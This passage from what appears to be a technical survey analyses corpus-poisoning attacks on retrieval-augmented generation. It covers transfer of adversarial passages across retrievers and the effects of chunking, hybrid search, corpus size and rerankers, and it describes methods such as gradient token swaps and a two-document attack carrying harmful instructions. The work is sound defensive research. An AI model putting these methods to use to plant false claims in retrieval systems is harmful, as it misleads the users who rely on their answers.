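The method that did best on the proxy scored zero on the other three models. On ANCE, Vec2Text kept 24% of its proxy hit rate and DIGA kept 16%, but both kept under 2% on DPR-nq. NFCorpus has 323 test queries, so a hit rate of 9.2% is about 30 queries and 0.6% is two. The setting was also easy for the attacker because the 50 adversarial passages made up over 1% of the collection.

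Vec2Text produces the most natural text of the three. DIGA produces a jumble of distinctive words with much higher perplexity, yet it transferred about as well. This suggests that the choice of words matters more than arranging them into sentences. DIGA did best on BM25, which only counts matching words, and this is consistent with the same explanation.

Vec2Text and DIGA also lost at least 90% of their success when Wang and colleagues kept GTR-base as the search model but switched to a different collection and its queries. By contrast, Zhong and colleagues found that their token-swap passages still worked on other collections, provided the search model stayed the same. The two studies used different proxies, so the comparison is loose, but it fits the idea that token swaps exploit the model, while Vec2Text and DIGA depend more on the passage's subject.

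### On-topic text does much better

The highest transfer rates in a large test come from an attack that starts with a relevant passage. Qian (2026), in *SilentRetrieval*, takes the passage that the proxy, Contriever, ranks first for a known query and trims or extends it to about 100 tokens. A search then edits it. At each step it picks the three positions with the largest gradients, considers ten replacements for each, and tests combinations of three swaps together. Changing several words at once helps to keep the text readable, because replacing a noun often means changing its adjective or verb too. The objective is

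$$\max_d\; s_P(q,d)-\lambda\,\max\bigl(0,\text{PPL}(d)-50\bigr)$$

where PPL is perplexity under GPT-2 and $\lambda$ is 0.1. About 95% of ordinary NQ passages fall below 50, and the search rejects any candidate above it.

In the second stage, a language model (Llama 2 7B) writes up to five versions of a sentence that continues the passage and makes the false claim. Qian keeps the versions that clearly state the claim, resemble the passage and stay under the perplexity limit, then uses the one that resembles the passage most. The finished texts have an average perplexity of 32.4, compared with 28.4 for ordinary passages.

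Qian tested transfer by leaving the texts unchanged and rebuilding the index with five other retrievers. The collection of 361,000 passages includes one adversarial passage for each of 3,452 NQ queries. Attack success rate (ASR) here is the share of queries for which GPT-4 judged that the answer endorsed the false claim.

| Retriever | HR@10 | Share of proxy's HR@10 | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever (proxy) | 84.6% | 100% | 57.5% |
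| DPR | 72.8% | 86% | 44.1% |
| BGE-base | 67.3% | 80% | 40.6% |
| OpenAI text-embedding-ada-002 | 64.7% | 76% | 39.8% |
| ColBERTv2 | 61.4% | 73% | 37.2% |
| Cohere embed-v3 | 57.2% | 68% | 34.6% |
| Average of the five targets | 64.7% | 76% | 39.3% |

ColBERTv2 differs most from the proxy in design. It stores a vector for every token and matches each query token to the closest one in the passage. The attack still worked slightly better on it than on Cohere's model.

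These results don't contradict the zeros that Li and colleagues found, because the two attacks differ in almost every respect.

| | Token-swap attack | SilentRetrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Starting text | A random passage | The top search result for the query |
| Queries | Unseen; one passage per group of queries | Known; one passage per query |
| Limit on unnatural text | None | Perplexity of at most 50 |
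| Collection | 2.68 million passages | 361,000 passages |
| Counts as a hit | Top 20 | Top 10 |
| Hit rate on other models | Mostly 0.0% | 57–73% |

The starting text and the known query probably matter most. In terms of the invented example, SilentRetrieval starts near the cutoff, while the token-swap attack starts far below it.

The absolute figures warrant some caution. Qian also ran GASLITE, Ben-Tov and Sharif's attack, with one passage per query on Contriever and MS MARCO, and got an HR@10 of 72.1%. Ben-Tov and Sharif reported 100% in the same setting. Qian seems to have used the fluent variant, which would explain part of the gap, but perhaps not all of it.

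Papers on other attacks that produce readable text also report transfer. *RefineRAG* (Wang, Wang and Wang, 2026) has a language model write short passages that support a false answer, then replaces single words with alternatives that fit the context and raise the similarity on Contriever. The attacker adds five of these passages per question, and the system retrieves five passages. With Vicuna 7B writing the answers, the share of NQ questions that got the attacker's answer was 85% on Contriever, 80% on Contriever-ms and 68% on ANCE. On MS MARCO, the figures were 81%, 66% and 60%.

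A weak model can serve as the proxy. *VerTox* (2026) trained a text generator against a single dense retriever, SimLM-base, the weakest search model in the study. The generated documents still affected stronger dense retrievers and a commercial embedding model.

### Fluency or subject?

Fluent text in these studies is nearly always on-topic too, which makes it hard to test the usual explanation for the results, that fluent text transfers and gibberish doesn't. In *Unsupervised Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Continuous Space for Dense Retrieval*, Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues (2025) provide a useful test of whether fluency or topic matters, although they draw a different conclusion from it.

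The attacker takes the document that SimLM ranks first for a query and tries to turn it into nonsense that SimLM still ranks highly. A small network shifts the document's token vectors so that they stay close to the originals but decode into different words. A second network turns the shifted vectors back into text. The resulting text repeats words from the subject but makes no sense. The comparison included HotFlip and an unoptimised control that replaces 30% of the document's words at random.

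The next table describes the three kinds of text on TREC DL 2019, one of the six test sets. BLEU measures word overlap with the original document on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Text | Perplexity | Overlap with original (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|
| 30% of words replaced at random | 1,638 | 0.35 |
| New attack | 189 | 0.09 |
| HotFlip | 6,033 | 0.02 |

Li and colleagues then tried the texts on four other ranking models, including DPR and ColBERTv2. The new attack beat HotFlip on most test sets, which they attribute to its lower perplexity. But the random control did best, with a perplexity nearly nine times that of the new attack, so perplexity can't explain the order of these results. Word overlap can explain it, since texts that kept more of the original document transferred better.

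The study sets the control aside because its text still means much the same as the original, whereas the attack is meant to fill search results with nonsense. That reason would not apply to an attacker who wants to plant a false claim.

This study used a lenient measure of success. An attack counted if the new document outranked at least one relevant document, and queries in TREC DL 2019 have 95 relevant documents on average. On the proxy, even text made by adding random noise to the token vectors succeeded 73.5% of the time, though it reached the top ten for only 2.3% of queries. The order of the methods is therefore more informative than their success rates. It is less clear which targets are harder to attack. DPR was almost always harder than ColBERTv2 in this study, but Qian found the opposite.

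*Someone Hid It!* gives more evidence for the importance of the subject. In its attack on retrievers built on large language models, the attacker adds ten tokens to the end of a relevant document and tunes them on Qwen1.5-4B, without knowing the query. A language model first writes several queries that might lead to the document. The search then alternates between changing the ten tokens to push the document away from the queries and changing the queries to bring them back towards the document. Changing the queries is meant to make the attack work across different wordings.

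Li and colleagues also tested text written by a language model that was given the real query and told to make the document harder to find. The table gives the share of relevant documents in the top 50, averaged over four datasets; a successful attack lowers this share.

| Target retriever | No attack | Ten tuned tokens | Text by a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-7B | 44.2% | 37.5% | 49.4% |
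| SFR-Embedding-Mistral | 42.8% | 40.5% | 46.2% |
| E5-Mistral-7B | 39.6% | 35.4% | 43.7% |
| EmbeddingGemma-300M | 41.9% | 39.9% | 45.9% |
| Jina-embeddings-v3 | 43.4% | 40.8% | 45.7% |
| Granite-Embedding-R2 | 33.4% | 32.3% | 35.6% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | 33.3% | 32.9% | 36.2% |

The tuned tokens had the largest effect on Qwen1.5-7B, the model most closely related to the proxy, and almost none on the newer Qwen3 model. In the last column, the language model's text made the documents easier to find on all seven retrievers, even though it was instructed to do the opposite. Li and colleagues suggest that a language model tends to write related words whatever its instructions. If so, a few relevant words raised a document's rank on all seven models without any proxy.

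The attack's best version also works at the level of words. It compares the vectors of individual input tokens, before the proxy combines them, rather than the proxy's finished embeddings. On Qwen1.5-7B, this version lowered the share of relevant documents found from 44.2% to 37.5%, while a version tuned on the finished embeddings lowered it only to 43.4%. On the Jina and Gemma models, the two versions differed by about one percentage point or less. The token version may do better because a finished embedding depends on how one particular model combines tokens, while the input vectors mostly reflect which words are present. The main results don't include a test with ten random tokens, so part of the drop could come from adding irrelevant text.

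Attacks that hide a document probably transfer more easily than attacks that promote one, because almost any off-topic text moves a document away from its subject, while promotion has to move it close to a particular query. When Li and colleagues reversed the attack to promote a randomly chosen document for unrelated queries, the share of queries that returned it in the top 50 rose from 0.2% to 0.6%.

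### How much of the transfer comes from tuning

If relevant text does well on every model, a tuned passage's transfer rate is weak evidence on its own that the tuning transfers. The same text without the tuning also needs to be tested on the same target, and that comparison is missing.

SilentRetrieval reports this control only for its proxy, Contriever, and not for any of its five target models. On that model, the starting passage with the false claim added but no tuning had an HR@10 of 38.2%, compared with 84.6% for the full attack, so tuning added 46 percentage points.

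The average of 64.7% on those targets therefore doesn't show how much tuning added. If the untuned text also reached 38.2% on them, tuning added about 26 points, more than half of its effect on the proxy, but if the untuned text reached 60%, tuning added only about five points.

The 38.2% is lower than one might expect, because the starting passage was the top result for its query and the added sentence had to resemble it. Qian's explanation is that an embedding represents the whole passage, so one relevant sentence can still shift it a long way. That may be truer of Contriever than of other models. Tuning clearly matters on the proxy, though, since tuned passages that started from random text in the collection reached an HR@10 of about 63% in a separate run.

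RefineRAG has the same gap. Tuning its texts by replacing words raised their share of the top five places on Contriever from 73% to 89% for NQ questions, but raised the attack success rate with Vicuna only from 82% to 85%. If tuning adds so little on the proxy, it is unlikely to explain much of the 68% on ANCE. The untuned texts are an imperfect control because the first stage already selects for candidates that score well on Contriever.

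In Joint-GCG, Wang and colleagues also tested their texts without the tuned tokens, so the effect of tuning can be calculated. They moved the tuned texts between Contriever-ms and BGE, another free embedding model, and reported retrieval rates of 80% to 100%. On Contriever-ms, tuning made little difference. The untuned text reached the top five for 98% of questions, and texts tuned on BGE did so for 96% or 100%, depending on the answering model.

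Transfer in the other direction, to BGE, leaves more room for improvement. The table shows the share of 100 MS MARCO questions for which the adversarial text reached BGE's top five. One set of texts was tuned with Llama 3 as the answering model and the other with Qwen2.

| Text | With Llama 3 | With Qwen2 |
|---|---|---|
| No tuned tokens | 70% | 70% |
| Tuned on the answering model only | 74% | 73% |
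| Tuned on Contriever-ms and the answering model | 87% | 80% |
| Tuned on BGE and the answering model | 99% | 99% |

A natural measure of transfer is the share of the possible gain that survives the move. With $H$ for the hit rate on the target,

$$R=\frac{H_{\text{tuned on proxy}}-H_{\text{untuned}}}{H_{\text{tuned on target}}-H_{\text{untuned}}}$$

For Llama 3 this is (87 − 70)/(99 − 70), or 59%, and for Qwen2 it is 34%. The second row of the table is arguably a fairer baseline, because its texts also carry 32 tuned tokens, but ones tuned without a retriever. With that baseline the shares fall to 52% and 26%. With only 100 questions, a difference of seven to ten points could be partly due to chance. Still, this is the best evidence that gradient tuning on one embedding model can help on another when the text is already about the question. It is consistent with *Confundo* (2026), where tuning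 on a single embedding model helped mainly against systems using that model, and tuning on three together also helped against others.

The studies compare as follows.

| Attack | Untuned, on-topic control on the proxy | The same control on the targets |
|---|---|---|
| SilentRetrieval | 38.2% in the top ten | Not reported |
| RefineRAG (NQ) | 73% of the top five places | Not reported |
| Vec2Text and DIGA | Not reported | Not reported |
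| Joint-GCG | 98% (Contriever-ms) or 70% (BGE) in the top five | Yes, since each model also served as the target |
| Continuous-space attack | Yes | Yes; it beat the tuned text |

A control with untuned passages takes little work to run. *TROPT* (2026), an open framework for optimising text, includes one for passages tuned directly on two embedding models. It indexes MS MARCO with ten malicious passages, once without their tuned part and once with it. A transfer study would only have to repeat both runs on models that the attacker never used. Adding a version with the same number of random edits would help separate the effect of tuning from the damage that any edit does.

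## The effect of chunking, hybrid search and corpus size

Most of the transfer tests so far added each adversarial passage to the collection whole and ran a single vector search. Chunking, word matching and a larger collection can each cost an adversarial passage its place in the results, but they can cost an honest document its place too. To isolate the loss that comes from optimisation, an experimenter would have to measure both:

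$$\text{specific loss}=\left(H^{\text{adv}}_{\text{before}}-H^{\text{adv}}_{\text{after}}\right)-\left(H^{\text{ord}}_{\text{before}}-H^{\text{ord}}_{\text{after}}\right)$$

$H$ is the hit rate, measured before and after a change to the pipeline, for adversarial passages and for ordinary passages on the same subject. Published tests usually give the change in hit rate only for adversarial passages, so most of the evidence on ordinary passages is indirect.

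### Where the cut falls

Many adversarial texts have one part that gets them retrieved and another that carries the false claim. PoisonedRAG puts the retrieval part first, followed by the claim. If a chunk boundary falls between the two, the chunk that better matches the query won't contain the false claim.

Zou and colleagues found that texts containing only the question fill the search results but change almost no answers. If a system split all five of an attack's texts between the question and the claim, the five question-only chunks could take all five places in the results and push out the chunks containing the claims.

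How often a boundary hits the text is a matter of length. Suppose a text of $L$ tokens sits at a random position in a long document, and the system uses chunks of $C$ tokens that overlap by $O$. If $L$ is no greater than $C$, the chance that at least one chunk contains the whole text is

$$P(\text{whole})=\min\left(1,\ \frac{C-L+1}{C-O}\right)$$

| Chunk settings | 40-token text | 130-token text |
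|---|---|---|
| 128 tokens, no overlap | 70% | 0% |
| 300 tokens, no overlap | 87% | 57% |
| 800 tokens, 400 overlap | 100% | 100% |

The longer text is roughly the size of a SilentRetrieval passage with its false sentence added. The second-to-last row uses AWS's default chunk size, and the last row uses OpenAI's default settings. AWS also keeps sentences whole, which the formula ignores. At these sizes, a short text usually stays whole, but cuts are a much bigger problem for long texts in small chunks.

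In the *Confundo* experiments, the attacker hides one text per question in a longer document, the system cuts the document into small chunks of 128 tokens, and the three best chunks go to the language model. On questions about the Harry Potter books, with Llama 3 8B writing the answers, the best of four earlier attacks, AuthChain, reached an ASR of 54%, meaning that 54% of questions got the attacker's chosen wrong answer. AuthChain's texts average 115 words, which is probably too long for a 128-token chunk, so nearly all of them must have been split, yet more than half of the attacks still worked. This is probably because most of the earlier attacks, though not PoisonedRAG, repeat the question and the false answer several times, so a fragment can still contain both.

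The attack that *Confundo* introduces uses texts of about 31 words and reached 88% ASR in the same test. Its generator is trained to write texts that still work after chunking splits them. One comparison removes the study's "pipeline optimisation", which probably means this training and perhaps training on rephrased questions too. Without it, the system still retrieved the text for 91% of questions, down from 100%, but ASR fell from 88% to 59% with Llama 3 and to 62% with Qwen3 8B. If the attack succeeded only when its text was retrieved, the share of retrieved texts that changed the answer fell from 88% to about two thirds, so the main loss in this test came after retrieval. The retriever can still easily find a fragment that matches the question, but the fragment may no longer contain enough of the claim to change the answer.

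Some of the earlier attacks worked better as chunk size grew, but the attack from *Confundo* became slightly less effective because its short text made up less of each chunk. The same dilution would affect an ordinary sentence in a long section on another topic.

### Does chunking remove two thirds of the signal?

Nie and colleagues report much heavier damage to retrieval itself. They measured the signal retention rate (the best chunk's similarity to the query, divided by the whole document's) on 100 NQ documents per attack, with chunks of 128, 256 and 512 characters. At 128 characters, the median was 0.319 for PoisonedRAG, 0.297 for Joint-GCG and 0.343 for an attack called RAG Paradox. Every document fell below 0.70, the level that Nie and colleagues say a chunk needs for a reranker to promote it reliably. (Their own attack, built to survive chunking, had a median of 0.807.)

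English text averages around four characters per token, so the 128-character chunks are about 32 tokens, a tenth of AWS's default, and even the 512-character chunks are only about 128 tokens. The results therefore don't cover the chunk sizes that the large providers use by default.

The PoisonedRAG figure is also hard to explain. In the black-box version, which Nie and colleagues used to test attack success, the text opens with the question. A ten-word question takes up perhaps 60 characters, so the first 128-character chunk should contain all of it plus about a dozen words of the claim. That chunk should match the query at least as well as the complete text does, which would put the retention rate near or above 1. Cosine similarity can't exceed 1, so a retention rate of 0.319 means that the best chunk had a cosine of at most 0.319, which is very low for a chunk that contains the query word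 for word.

The results for larger chunks are also odd. At 512 characters, the median retention rates for the three earlier attacks were higher by 0.387 to 0.394, at roughly 0.7. But an original PoisonedRAG text is a question plus about 30 words, or some 250 characters, so it would fit whole into a 512-character chunk and have a retention rate of exactly 1. The test documents may have been much longer, for example because the text sat inside a page, but then the rest of the page should have lowered the whole document's similarity and raised the retention rate.

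For one of the two chunking methods that Nie and colleagues tested, low values are difficult to get at all. In late chunking, the embedding model reads the whole document first, and the system then averages the token vectors within each chunk. If the document vector is the average over all tokens, it is also a weighted average of the chunk vectors, with weights $w_i$ that add up to 1:

$$f(q)\cdot f(D)=\sum_i w_i\, f(q)\cdot f(c_i)\ \le\ \max_i\, f(q)\cdot f(c_i)$$

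With a dot product, the best chunk therefore scores at least as high as the document, so the retention rate can't fall below 1 if the document's score is positive. With cosine similarity, the rate can fall below 1, but a retention rate of 0.3 would require the embeddings of a document's chunks to point in very different directions. Early chunking, which embeds each chunk separately, has no such guarantee.

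Low retention is more plausible for a text whose high score depends on one long sequence of tuned tokens, because cutting the sequence destroys it. It is less plausible for PoisonedRAG. The white-box version of PoisonedRAG, which edits the question, might behave differently from the black-box version. Nie and colleagues don't report the retention rate of ordinary documents, so even if the figure of 0.3 is correct, it doesn't show that adversarial text has lower retention than ordinary text.

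Their accuracy results without an attack serve as a rough control. On NQ, GPT-4o answered 46.2% of questions correctly with retrieval alone and 45.1% with chunking and reranking added. The accuracy of the other five models stayed about the same or rose. The longer pipeline therefore seems to have still retrieved honest documents well, while the success of the three earlier attacks fell by more than half. This suggests that the loss was specific to adversarial text, but the test added chunking and the reranker together, so it doesn't show how much of the loss was due to chunking.

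### Rephrased questions

A text that copies one wording of a question, or was tuned on it, can lose its advantage when a user words the question differently. Honest documents aren't written for one exact wording, so they don't have this advantage. The studies disagree on how much this difference matters.

In *Confundo*, rephrasing the questions reduced the success of earlier attacks by 40–50%, but reduced that of the paper's own attack, which had trained on several wordings, by only 7%. The 40–50% is probably relative to each attack's original success rate, because *Confundo* also reports that the earlier attacks lost up to half of their effectiveness.

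Qian found a smaller but substantial loss for SilentRetrieval. The attack changed the answer for 57.5% of questions as originally worded, and for 38.9% it also succeeded on all three rephrasings. About a third of the original successes thus failed on at least one rephrasing. Qian examined 200 of these failures and attributed 43.5% to a change in what the search retrieved. In another 31%, the language model gave a hedged answer, and in 24.5%, competing passages outweighed the adversarial text. Changes in retrieval therefore explain the loss of only about 14% of the original successes.

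By contrast, Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, found that having a language model reword each question before the search had almost no effect on most attacks. They tested 13 attacks on the same system, which used Contriever for retrieval and GPT-4o-mini for the answers. ASR here is the share of questions that get the attacker's intended response, as judged by GPT-4o-mini. For black-box PoisonedRAG on NQ, it was 62% with and without rewording. Among the seven attacks that aim for a particular false answer, the largest drop was five percentage points, and two did better on reworded questions. AgentPoison, which makes the system refuse any question containing a specific tuned trigger string, had the largest drop overall, from 99% to 48%.

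The number of adversarial texts may explain much of the disagreement. Judging by their retrieval scores, Zhang and colleagues added five texts per question in each attack, and the system retrieved five. Most NQ questions bring up only one passage with the correct answer, so little can displace the adversarial texts even if they match the new wording less well. In *Confundo*, one text, possibly split in two, competes for three places with chunks from the same book or article. This seems closer to the situation of an attacker who manages to edit one page of a company's documentation.

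### What word matching blocks

BM25 gives a chunk with none of the query's words a score of zero, regardless of its vector. Unconstrained token swaps raise vector similarity without any requirement to include the query's words, which is why the HotFlip passages in the earlier transfer test never reached BM25's top 20.

Hybrid search turns that zero into a handicap. One way to combine the two searches is to rescale both scores to run from 0 to 1 for each query and take a weighted sum:

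$$\text{score}(q,d)=\alpha\,\hat v(q,d)+(1-\alpha)\,\hat b(q,d)$$

Here $\hat v$ is the vector score, $\hat b$ is the BM25 score and $\alpha$ is the weight on vectors. An adversarial passage with the best possible vector score and no matching words gets $\alpha$. An ordinary passage beats it if

$$\hat b>\frac{\alpha\,(1-\hat v)}{1-\alpha}$$

An ordinary passage with a vector score of 0.9 needs a word score of only 0.24 to outrank the token string when $\alpha=0.7$, and 0.05 when $\alpha=0.3$. A few reasonably relevant documents can therefore push the token string out of the top five. This loss is specific to optimised text, since a normal document on the subject nearly always shares some words with the query.

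Adding word matching to a retriever probably makes PoisonedRAG's black-box text easier to retrieve, because that text copies the question. BM25 also favours short chunks. With the common settings $k_1=1.5$ and $b=0.75$ and an average chunk length of 100 words, a query word that appears once in a 40-word text adds about 37% more to the score than it would in an average-length chunk. The average-length chunk would have to use the word twice to exceed that score.

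Qian's fluent passages, which start from a relevant document and were not tuned for word matching, fall in between. Switching from Contriever alone to hybrid search lowered the share of queries with the adversarial passage in the top ten from 84.6% to 79.2%. ASR, here the share of answers that GPT-4 judged to endorse the false claim, fell from 57.5% to 52.3%.

### From 38% to zero, and back

*Semantic Chameleon* (Thornton, 2026) reports the most striking result for hybrid search, using an attack with two documents. One looks harmless and links ordinary subjects to the attacker's subject, and the other carries the harmful instructions. A gradient-guided search changes at most 15% of the tokens in each document and keeps GPT-2 perplexity below 100, so the text is still readable English.

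Thornton ran 50 such attacks on 67,941 posts from Security Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site, using an OpenAI embedding model. With vector search alone, both documents reached the top five in 19 of the 50 attacks (38%). With hybrid search, this never happened, whether $\alpha$ was 0.7, 0.5 or 0.3. Zero out of 50 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%.

Thornton then changed the objective to reward both vector similarity and overlap with the query's words. The paper reports 20–44% success against hybrid search. This range and the 38% measure different things, so the apparent partial recovery from zero may be misleading. The stricter measure, which Thornton calls overall success, also requires the documents to stay out of the results for most harmless queries, to avoid notice. The table separates the two measures.

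| Attack and search | Documents searched | Both documents in top five | Also rarely retrieved otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vector objective, vector search | 67,941 | 38% | 6% |
| Vector objective, hybrid search | 67,941 | 0% | 0% |
| Joint objective, hybrid search | 2,000 | 100% | 20–44% |

When retrieval alone counted as success, the attack with the joint objective succeeded every time. On the stricter measure, it did better against hybrid search than the original attack did against plain vector search.

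The joint attack also had a much easier target, a sample of 2,000 posts instead of the full 67,941. There is no result for the vector-only attack on that sample, so the table doesn't separate the new objective's contribution to the recovery from the effect of having 97% fewer competitors. Inserting the query's words into the documents by hand, in 25 configurations, achieved nothing. That makes the jump to 100% look even more like an effect of the smaller collection, although the joint search may have placed the words better.

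A test on another collection supports this suspicion. Thornton took 2,000 Wikipedia articles from FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, and ran 25 attacks (five scenarios, five times each) with the vector objective. Both documents reached the top five every time, under vector search and under all three hybrid settings. All 25 attacks failed the stricter measure because the documents were also retrieved for nearly every harmless query. Thornton attributes this to Wikipedia's general vocabulary, in which security terms stand out. In other words, a small sample of Wikipedia contains hardly any competing articles about bypassing a login.

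Word matching alone probably doesn't explain the zero on Security Stack Exchange, because the attack documents were readable text about the query's subject and must have shared some of its words. The site also has many legitimate posts on the same subjects that score well on both word matching and embedding similarity, and the hybrid score favours those. An operator whose collection has few documents on a subject can expect less protection.

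Thornton recommends giving word matching at least half of the weight, but on the stricter measure the joint attack succeeded more often at those settings, with rates of 36% at $\alpha=0.5$ and 44% at 0.3, compared with 20% at 0.7. An attacker who knows that the system uses hybrid search can exploit a heavy weight on words, and matching words is the easier half of the task.

Thornton also tried three attacks on a collection of 156,777 documents from a network security company. Attack documents written for other collections and a different embedding model were never retrieved. Those tuned on the system's own embedding model and written for the company's products ranked first or second every time. There were only three cases, and both the model and the subject matter changed between the two runs, so the results are little evidence of which change mattered.

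### Larger collections

A bigger collection raises the cut-off score that any passage, adversarial or honest, has to beat. If one passage outranks an adversarial passage in a collection of 100,000, about 210 would outrank it in a collection of 21 million, assuming the added passages resemble the original ones.

Qian measured the effect on SilentRetrieval using Contriever, the model the passages were tuned on, so these figures do not include transfer loss.

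| Passages in collection | HR@10 | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 86.4% | 59.8% |
| 361,000 | 84.6% | 57.5% |
| 1 million | 81.4% | 53.4% |
| 5 million | 79.3% | 49.1% |
| 10 million | 77.8% | 46.2% |
| 21 million | 74.2% | 41.5% |

Making the collection 210 times larger lowered HR@10 by 12 percentage points, or about five points for each tenfold increase. For most queries, fewer than ten of the millions of added passages outranked the adversarial one. This is partly because Qian's 361,000-passage collection already contained the correct passages and the "hard negatives", passages chosen because they are easily mistaken for correct ones. The passages added after that were a broad sample of Wikipedia, and few of them would have been relevant to any given question. The figures for collections of 5 million passages or more come from a subset of 1,500 queries and have a margin of error of two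 to two and a half points.

Success in changing the answer (ASR) fell faster than retrieval as the collection grew. At 100,000 passages, there were 69 changed answers for every 100 hits in the top ten, and at 21 million there were 56. If the ratio had stayed at 69, ASR would have fallen to about 51% instead of 41.5%. Qian suggests that better non-adversarial passages in the larger collection dilute the false claim. Some of the drop may occur because the language model receives only the top five passages, so an adversarial passage that slips from fourth place to eighth still counts as a hit in the top ten but can no longer affect the answer.

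The larger collection would also have pushed down an ordinary passage that started at the same rank, but Qian doesn't report how far. Nothing in the table suggests that optimised text is especially sensitive to collection size. Token strings that barely make the cut-off on a small collection might be more sensitive, but this test didn't include any.

### More correct answers

The content of competing passages can matter far more than their number. Zhang and colleagues tested this with expanded versions of five datasets. For each of the 100 targeted questions, they had GPT-4o-mini write five or 30 extra texts supporting the correct answer, and put the question at the start of each text. This barely changes the size of the collection. NQ grows from 2,681,468 texts to 2,681,968 with five per question and 2,684,468 with 30, an increase of about 0.1% at most.

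The table shows the ASR on NQ and, in brackets, the approximate share of the top five places held by adversarial texts. AGGD is a gradient-based attack related to white-box PoisonedRAG. CorruptRAG-AK, which some of the same researchers developed, uses a language model to write texts that can each work alone.

| Attack | Original NQ | Five correct texts added | 30 correct texts added |
|---|---|---|---|
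| PoisonedRAG, black-box | 62% (96%) | 11% (48%) | 3% (19%) |
| PoisonedRAG, white-box | 64% (96%) | 15% (53%) | 5% (24%) |
| AGGD | 51% (78%) | 4% (20%) | 0% (7%) |
| CorruptRAG-AK | 88% (95%) | 50% (40%) | 20% (17%) |

The shares for black-box PoisonedRAG are close to what chance would produce. When five adversarial and five correct texts all open with the question, an even split would give the adversarial texts half of the places, and they took 48%. Against 30 correct texts, an even split would give them 14%, and they took 19%. Copying the question gave the adversarial texts a large advantage, which almost disappeared once the correct texts copied it too. Any text would therefore suffer most of this retrieval loss against such competitors. The exception is AGGD, whose texts fell to about half of an even share. White-box PoisonedRAG stayed above an even share, so gradient tuning didn't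 consistently help or hurt.

The effect on the answer is even larger. Black-box PoisonedRAG still filled half of the top five but changed only 11% of the answers, because the language model now also received several texts that agreed on the correct answer. CorruptRAG-AK filled slightly less of the top five but changed 50%. The persuasiveness of each text evidently matters a lot when the model receives texts supporting both the correct and the incorrect answer.

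Few real collections contain 30 correct passages that open with the user's exact question, so the last column is close to a best case for the defender. A support site that repeats the same question and answer on several help pages is closer to the version with five. A company wiki that covers each subject once is more like the original NQ, where a question typically retrieves one correct passage.

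## The effect of rerankers

The retrieval steps described so far choose which chunks the language model reads by vector similarity and shared words. A reranker ignores those scores and rescores the candidates by how well each one answers the query. This blocks some adversarial passages and helps others, and published measurements of how well attacks work after reranking differ widely.

### Why a tuned passage can lose or win

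A string of tuned tokens can have a high vector similarity to a query even if no part of it corresponds to anything in the query. A cross-encoder processes the query and the candidate text together, so it can detect whether they correspond. For example, if a query asks when the Harwick bridge (an invented example) opened, the cross-encoder can connect "when" to a year in a sentence, and the year to the sentence's verb and the name of the bridge. A tuned string contains no such sentence, so its high vector similarity shouldn't help it at the reranking stage.

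Training pushes in the same direction. Many rerankers learn from MS MARCO, in which people marked passages that answer real queries. A common loss for a marked passage $d^+$ and an unmarked passage $d^-$ is

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\bigl(s(q,d^+)\bigr)-\log\bigl(1-\sigma(s(q,d^-))\bigr)$$

The function $\sigma$ turns a score into a number between 0 and 1. The loss falls as marked passages score higher and unmarked ones score lower, whether or not the passages are true. If an accurate page says the bridge opened in 1931 and the attacker's passage says 1947, both look like answers and should score about the same. The attacker's passage may even score higher, because it can give the date in the first sentence, while the accurate page might mention it halfway through a paragraph. The score alone can't be used to identify the false passage, but in *Defending RAG Against Knowledge Poisoning Using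 Cross-Encoder Activation Signals*, Moradi, Alizadeh Noughabi and colleagues (2026) use the reranker's internal activations to detect poisoned passages.

The table shows an invented case with 50 candidates and a cutoff of five. Each row is a separate test with one adversarial passage. The fifth-best ordinary candidate has a reranker score of 4.0.

| Adversarial passage | Place in vector search | Reranker score | Place after reranking | Reaches the language model? |
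|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token string | 1 | −6.2 | 50 | No |
| On-topic text that doesn't answer the query | 3 | 1.1 | 17 | No |
| Fluent false answer | 38 | 6.8 | 2 | Yes |
| The same answer in less suitable words | 61 | Never scored | – | No |

The reranker excludes the first two passages and lets the third through, whereas a system with no reranker that passed on the top five results from vector search would have done the opposite. The reranker also makes the first stage easier for a fluent false answer, which now has to rank only in the top 50 instead of the top five. Raising the limit to 100 candidates would let the fourth passage reach the reranker, but it would also bring in more legitimate passages that might rank above it.

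### Two very different measurements

Nie and colleagues ran three earlier attacks on a system with only a retriever and a language model, and then on one that also had chunking and a reranker. They measured attack success rate (ASR) as the share of target questions for which the response matched the attacker's answer. Qian added a small cross-encoder, MiniLM-L6, as a reranker to the system that SilentRetrieval attacks, and measured ASR as the share of queries for which GPT-4 judged that the answer endorsed the false claim. Both sets of results are for NQ. GPT-4o wrote the answers in Nie and colleagues' tests, and Llama 2 7B wrote them in Qian's.

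| Attack | Stages added | Measure | Before | After | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, black-box | Chunking and reranker | ASR | 88.2% | 13.3% | 15% |
| RAG Paradox | Chunking and reranker | ASR | 90.2% | 15.1% | 17% |
| Joint-GCG | Chunking and reranker | ASR | 94.3% | 32.2% | 34% |
| SilentRetrieval | Reranker | ASR | 57.5% | 46.8% | 81% |
| SilentRetrieval | Reranker | HR@5 | 76.8% | 62.4% | 81% |
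| SilentRetrieval | Reranker | HR@10 | 84.6% | 73.2% | 87% |

The drops were large across six language models and three datasets, not just with GPT-4o or on NQ. PoisonedRAG fell to 12–17%, and Joint-GCG to 27–37%.

In the SilentRetrieval results, the reranker protected answers by keeping adversarial passages out of the language model's prompt, which includes the top five passages. The adversarial passages that still got in were as persuasive as before. ASR fell by the same proportion as HR@5, and for every 100 queries with the adversarial passage in the top five, about 75 answers endorsed the false claim, both with and without the reranker.

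These are also net figures, so some adversarial passages may have climbed into the top ten while a larger number dropped out. Qian doesn't state how many candidates the reranker received, but it must have been more than ten, since reordering only ten passages can't change which ones are in the top ten.

Reranking doesn't seem to cause the same loss for non-adversarial passages. In the NICE system, reranking hardly changed how often the correct chunk was in the top ten. The two systems differ in many ways, but the contrast suggests that the 11-point loss for SilentRetrieval is mostly specific to adversarial text.

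In this test, larger rerankers did somewhat better. MiniLM-L12, which has 33 million parameters to MiniLM-L6's 22 million, lowered HR@10 to 68.9%. MonoT5-base, with 220 million, lowered it to 68.4%, but the difference between those two results is too small to mean much. MonoT5-base also added 340 milliseconds per query, compared with 180 for MiniLM-L12 and 120 for MiniLM-L6.

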